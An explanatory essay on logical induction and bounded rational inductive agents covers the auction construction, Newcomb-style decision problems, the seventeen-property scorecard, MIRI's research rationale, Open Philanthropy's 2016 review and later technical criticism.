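| The agent usually takes | Bill | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the $5 | $5 | $99 | $104 |
| the $10 | $10 | $1 | $11 |

When the agent explores, it changes which bill it takes but not the price, which does not reflect the exploration. In both rows, the agent finds that taking the $10 brings it $5 more, so it settles on the $10 and a total of $11. This is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects a person not to take a second box containing $1,000.

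A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would solve this problem but leave another. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss that the predictor does not. On tails, the agent gets only the bill it takes, $5 or $10. On heads, it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 on tails. The best plan is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, for an average of $57.50. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent gains nothing by following the plan, so it takes the $10 either way and averages about $10. Before the toss, it would have wanted to reprogram itself to follow the plan. *Updateless decision theory* avoids this problem by choosing a whole plan based on the beliefs the agent held before the observation. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a prior that one could go back to.

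### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues study an agent that chooses from a finite set of options in each round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. They avoid asking what the other options would have brought by leaving those rewards undefined. The agent cares only about the current round.

The agent also announces an estimate of its reward. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, satisfies two conditions with respect to a given class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit:

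- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. Its record, the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Without the first condition, the agent could ignore every hypothesis by always announcing an estimate of 1. For the five and ten problem, let the $10 bill be a reward of 1 and the $5 bill a reward of 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10" has a promise of 1, which is always met, so its record never falls below zero. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent then has to take the $10 in all but a vanishing fraction of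 rounds.

The promises make tests from different rounds comparable. An agent might happen to test a good rule mostly in rounds where every option gives a low reward, and a bad rule mostly in rounds where every option gives a high one. The bad rule would then have the higher average reward, but it would not have the better record when each rule's rewards are compared with what it promised.

To prove that BRIAs exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one from an auction. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. In round n, hypothesis number i also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowances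 add up without limit, so it keeps getting new chances, but the average total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

Total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so in this example it averages at most 0.0123 per round over the first 1,000 rounds and 0.000024 over the first million. Bad experiments are rarer than with forced exploration. If the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and bids that much, hypotheses whose recommendations yield no reward can win fewer than 50 of the first million rounds. But learning can be extremely slow. With only its allowance to bid from, the third hypothesis needs about 4,550 rounds before it can bid 1, and the tenth needs about 10⁴³. The theory also assumes that there is always another round, so it offers no protection against a mistake that ends the game.

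The auction is much faster to run than LIA, because the agent only has to find the highest bid, while LIA has to find prices that suit every trader at once. If the hypotheses may use on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) × q(t), where q can grow almost as slowly as one likes. The agent can't be quite as fast as the hypotheses, because one of them could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

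### Bets on binary digits

In round t, suppose the agent can choose between a fixed reward x and a bet that pays 1 if binary digit number 2ᵗ of pi is a 1, and 0 otherwise. The fixed reward may change from round to round. If half of these digits are 1s and the agent can't predict them, it should bet when x is below 0.5 and take the fixed reward when x is above 0.5. Two kinds of hypotheses lead it there:

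- One recommends the fixed reward and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x.
- Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Its tests bring 0.5 on average, so its record rises, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on.

The estimates therefore approach at least the larger of 0.5 and x, and the rewards have to match them on average. For this to happen, the agent must choose correctly in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero. It never states a probability for any digit. It may choose badly at first, and Oesterheld and colleagues deny that any theory could determine the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

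### Agents that predict each other

Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and therefore that the other option was better, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5, and in Newcomb's problem it learns to leave the $1,000.

The usual standard for learning from rewards is low *regret*, the gap between the reward received and the reward the best option would have given. In the example with the 0.5, a predictable agent always has high regret. Random choices can lower it, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have given 1. An agent that always takes the second option receives only 0.25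 but has no regret.

Their result about games says that two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. The proof constructs agents that estimate a reward of, say, 0.5, cooperate in most rounds and test hypotheses only in the others. When one agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1, the other agent defects too. The first agent gets only 0.3, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.7 and the agent may continue to reject it.

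Learners that minimise regret always end up defecting in this game. The theorem shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but it also allows pairs that defect almost all the time. The cooperation in the proof depends on the two agents coordinating their test rounds.

Like logical induction, the theory compares a reasoner with a class of limited rivals, relies on budgets and gives asymptotic guarantees. It does not assign prices to sentences, so it does not require the reasoner to be coherent or to have any opinion about statements on which no reward depends. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could restore coherence. They also conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomises its actions.

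In Newcomb's problem, BRIAs make the choice that evidential decision theory recommends. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither evidential nor causal decision theory accurately captures the problem's causal structure.

The argument that misled the agent about the $10 also helps the programs in *Math for AI safety* that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. If "both cooperate" has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem it does have a proof. A program that compared its own actions using a logical inductor's probabilities instead of proofs would still need a sensible probability for what follows from the action it doesn't take.

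## What an existence proof of a slow algorithm is worth

Nobody can run LIA on a realistic list of traders, and its probabilities alone would not tell an agent what to do. How much the theory is still worth depends on what kind of result it is. Chess has examples of four kinds:

| Kind of result | Perfect play in chess | Reasoning about unproved statements |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A move that secures the best outcome a player can force | The logical induction criterion |
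| Proof that something meets it | Games can't go on forever, so every position has such a move | Some computable market meets the criterion |
| Explicit but slow algorithm | Search every continuation to the end | LIA |
| Efficient algorithm | None known, but programs play very well | None |

A definition may describe something that doesn't exist. For example, no computable reasoner can have beliefs that become coherent and also become certain of every general law that holds in each case. The 2013 distribution of Hutter and his co-authors reaches only the second row, because no program can even approximate it. Logical induction reaches the third row, because the proof that a market can meet the criterion consists of a program that produces one. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

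### The scorecard

Before 2016 there was no agreement on what would count as a solution, so researchers proposed properties that a good reasoner should have and looked for conflicts among them. Garrabrant and colleagues scored LIA against seventeen:

| | Property | What it asks of a reasoner | Does LIA have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability | A program can compute the probabilities | Yes, by design |
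| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The final probabilities obey the laws of probability | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Probabilities roughly respect logical relations before the proofs arrive | Yes |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities match how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims given 30% are true | Yes, in a weakened form |
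| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory with listable axioms gets a positive probability | Yes |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, predictions rival Solomonoff's | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities behave sensibly | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes | Yes, with a margin of error |
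| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be better | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Yes, by design |
| 13 | Gaifman's condition | Seeing every case of a law leads to certainty about the law | No, and 1, 2 and 13 are incompatible |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | No |
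| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Questions about impossible situations get reasonable answers | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | Known facts can support a new theory that explains them | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues aimed only at properties 1 and 12, and the ten in between followed from the criterion. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics. The classical Dutch book argument supports probability theory in a similar way, since many good properties follow from its one condition.

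Property 14 may conflict with the others as well. In their 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues ask for polynomial time, preferably quadratic. But no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time. If efficiency means polynomial time, a cleverer program can't achieve it without a weaker version of property 12.

Property 17 comes from a puzzle about scientific theories. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Physicists counted this in favour of his theory, although astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades. An ideal Bayesian could not have done so, because it considers every hypothesis and all its consequences from the start, so an old observation can't later raise a theory's probability. In 1983 Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey speculated that solving the problem of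 logical omniscience would help here. Physicists in 1915 learned a mathematical fact, that Einstein's equations yield the observed orbit. A logical inductor can be unsure of such a fact and then learn it, and the probability it assigns to the theory may rise as a result. But the criterion doesn't determine how much it should rise on any particular day.

Some of the "yes" entries are also weaker than they look. Property 3 is meant to stop a reasoner that cannot yet run prg(7) from being certain of two mutually exclusive claims about it. The logical induction criterion allows such certainty, because running prg(7) takes only a finite time. The criterion only rules out making the same mistake about prg(n) forever as n grows. For property 4, Garrabrant and colleagues would distrust somebody who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 9. A logical inductor may be just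 as sure of this, with as little reason, for a very long time.

The result partly changed the calibration property. Under the theorem, a logical inductor's calibration record can look terrible for longer and longer stretches. According to the slides, a gambler who wants to avoid exploitation apparently needs to be calibrated only on bets that pay out soon enough. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about properties that hold only asymptotically or with errors that shrink slowly.

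### What was in doubt beforehand

Until 2016 nobody knew whether one reasoner could have all twelve properties. Soares (2016) recalls in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that the brute-force methods behind inductive coherence and EvOp did not fit together, and that attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. A single example proves that the properties are compatible, no matter how slowly it runs.

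The same holds for self-reference. One of the reviewers thought that the paradoxes behind Gödel's and Löb's theorems would probably not trouble a reasoner who judges its own reliability by the kind of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed, and noted that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. He said one goal of the research was to turn such intuitions into mathematics. A logical inductor is an example, since its beliefs about its own prices become accurate to within a margin that shrinks to zero, which proves that self-reference does not make such accuracy impossible.

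According to the slides, resisting exploitation, trusting oneself and learning faster than proofs arrive turned out to be more feasible than one might think, and built-in coherence less necessary. For example, LIA contains no rule that the prices of A and "not A" must add up to $1. It only balances bets, and it learns the rule because the deductive process settles bets that way.

A table in the slides lists short sets of axioms that are enough to define the ideal agent for rational choice and for probability theory, but it has only three question marks for logical uncertainty. One condition is enough to derive properties 2 to 11, but it refers to every efficient trader. In 2016 there was no short list of rules for beliefs that could replace that condition.

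### Starting with unlimited computers

Andrew Critch, who presented the slides, wants such a theory because nobody can inspect the code of AI systems that don't exist yet, so people reason about them as if they obeyed rational choice theory and probability theory. Both assume logical omniscience, as do Nash equilibria, the theory of efficient markets and much of the theory of auctions. With a model of a limited reasoner, researchers could ask the same questions without this assumption. Critch writes that he had not expected such a solution for at least a decade. He suggests that the same approach might also work for decision theory and reasoning about impossible actions, although Garrabrant described two major obstacles to this a year later.

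Soares explains why MIRI studied algorithms that nobody could run. Its researchers imagined designing a safe AI system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for problems that would remain even then. If fast heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, he argues, the heuristics probably won't work well either. When a reviewer complained that an earlier algorithm took exponential time, Soares answered that the existing ideals of induction were not computable, so he saw even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress.

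Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, describes a similar order of work in an email that Soares reproduces. His example is an AI system that has no preference about whether people switch it off. People first have to recognise that nobody knows how to build one. Then they solve the problem assuming unlimited computing power, and much later they find a version that works with the machine learning methods then in use. Yudkowsky expects the methods used in real systems to have very simple cores, and doesn't expect the complicated parts of a solution to carry over.

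Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have cited Claude Shannon's 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* as a precedent. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing automaton must contain a hidden person, because no machine could play the game. Shannon pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching every continuation. He estimated about 10¹²⁰ continuations, so a machine that examined a million a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which combined search with estimates of how good each position was, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

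But Shannon's paper also made the idea usable by having the program stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion positions, which would have taken Shannon's imagined machine about 17 minutes. The shortened search plays imperfect chess, but it usually plays better when it looks further ahead, and anyone can test it by playing against it. By the late 1950s, a program by Alex Bernstein and his colleagues could play complete games, though weakly.

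Garrabrant and colleagues suggested shortcuts for LIA too, but there is no known quick estimate, like counting pieces in chess, that would make a heavily shortened version useful straight away. The theorems also don't guarantee that prices improve steadily as one adds traders.

Ten years is short compared with the 47 between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory, so the precedent may still hold. But people chose this precedent knowing that it had succeeded, and one success doesn't tell us how often an impractical ideal leads to a practical method.

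### The verdict of a funder

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's research to decide whether to fund it. MIRI chose the five recent results to be reviewed, and three of them were direct forerunners or relatives of logical induction: inductive coherence, EvOp and an early draft of Kosoy's optimal estimators. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part, and Open Philanthropy reports that they found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper on computer-checked proofs as a notable exception. Its advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

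This verdict hardly applies to logical induction itself, which was the fifth result. MIRI asked for confidentiality and had not yet written it up. Only Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano, one of the advisors, saw a presentation and reviewed it; no outside academic did. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, while Open Philanthropy reserved judgment.

The advisors' doubts about the whole line of research do apply. They generally didn't believe that solving its problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to AI that transforms society within 20 years. Half of that period has passed, and developers build today's leading AI systems with deep learning.

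The finished paper got a warmer reception. Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, called it a "major 130-page paper" that directly addressed a question readers of his blog had often raised. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years, and gave as a main reason a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, unnamed but generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It saw the pros and cons much as before when it added about $2.65 million in 2019. The grants show that one well-placed expert thought highly of the result, but they don't settle whether it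 is useful.

### What "eventually" leaves out

One of the 2016 reviewers raised an objection to inductive coherence that applies equally to logical induction. A system with excellent asymptotic properties can be dangerous when computing power is limited, because those properties allow it to be certain of something unproved as long as more computing would correct the mistake. Missing some pattern, on the other hand, can be safe if the system is suitably unsure of itself. Another comment in the same review recommended studying whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how well things would go until researchers found a correction that also improved its performance.

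Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought it would be very hard to make highly capable AI systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason. This explains MIRI's choice of problem but doesn't address the objection that asymptotic results can mislead people about systems with a fixed amount of computation.

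The blogger nostalgebraist, posting on a forum as IAFF User 240, made a more mathematical objection. The criterion requires the reasoner to correct each recurring mistake eventually, but not by any particular day, so there need not be a day by which it has corrected even most of them. Suppose LIA stopped adding traders at number 3↑↑↑3. The proof that it meets the criterion would fail, and the theorems would no longer apply. But no price would change in anyone's lifetime, so the guarantees can't be what makes the program's output good or bad over that time.

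Nostalgebraist also compared two ways to find where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the curve and usually gets close within a few steps. Another method tries all fractions in an arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close as one likes, but the second does no more than meet that formal requirement. The comparison fits LIA, which searches for its prices by trying every finite list of fractions.

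Kosoy defended the paper in the same discussion, *Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction Paper*. He regards LIA as a proof that certain asymptotic properties are achievable, not as a practical algorithm, and points out that half of theoretical computer science is asymptotic. He argues that it is obvious that fractions can come close to any number, but not that one forecaster can withstand every trader on an infinite list. The theorems also don't need the whole list. A shortened list works if it includes one suitable trader, which is enough for the reasoner to learn, to within a given margin, that a sequence of sentences is true. Nostalgebraist replied that whether the method is any good then depends on the order of the list, which the criterion doesn't specify. Kosoy would put simpler traders first, as Solomonoff did with programs, but he did not yet know what good properties this would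 guarantee.

Kosoy also compared logical induction with the theory of learning from examples. In that theory, choosing the rule with the fewest errors works, given enough examples and a suitably limited set of rules. Finding the best rule is too hard for neural networks, so people improve a network in small steps, and Kosoy says nobody knows why this works. He hopes logical induction will have similarly efficient counterparts. But the example shows that a practical method can succeed without a theory that explains it, which weakens the case for solving the unlimited version first.

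Another participant found the asymptotic guarantees more worrying here than elsewhere in computer science. When someone finds an n¹²-step algorithm, a faster one may well follow. But no program can compute how long a logical inductor needs to get close to its final probabilities. Better approximations might shorten each day's computation, but the inductor would still not get through enough days for its probabilities to become accurate.

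A third participant replied that it is unreasonable to expect a single day after which every trader does badly. Four remote digits of pi have 10,000 possible values, and a reasoner who can't compute them should price each value at about a hundredth of a cent on the dollar. A trader with the right answer stored in its program can multiply its money by 10,000, even though the prices contain no mistake. One can instead ask for a limit on each trader's total winnings, which LIA provides, and one could set the traders' starting wealth by their simplicity. A single trader can also enforce many patterns at once, such as coherence among a growing set of sentences.

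This seems a good answer to the demand for one deadline for all traders, but it doesn't show whether a realistic list of traders would give useful prices in a reasonable time. The same participant used logical induction in research and still thought no practical algorithm was likely to look much like it. Finding stable prices is very hard, and one would need a good reason to do it at every step.

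### Uses since 2016

Lionel Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety*, discusses logical induction only briefly, and the passage mentions no working system that uses the theory.

The survey gives more space to another existence proof from the same circle of researchers. It concerns programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. The original version searches through proofs of any length. Critch later limited the length and showed that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked such arguments by computer, using software that writes the proofs for given pairs of programs. Levine's first open problem is to find how high the limit must be. He writes that an explicit answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", and suggests starting with a table of the lowest limits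 at which two simple programs cooperate.

The corresponding steps for logical induction would be to find explicit bounds for a well-chosen list of traders and run the small experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed. So far its closest relatives, such as Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models and the auction of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, are also theories, not deployed systems. The Dutch book tests that researchers now run on language models require only de Finetti's older idea.
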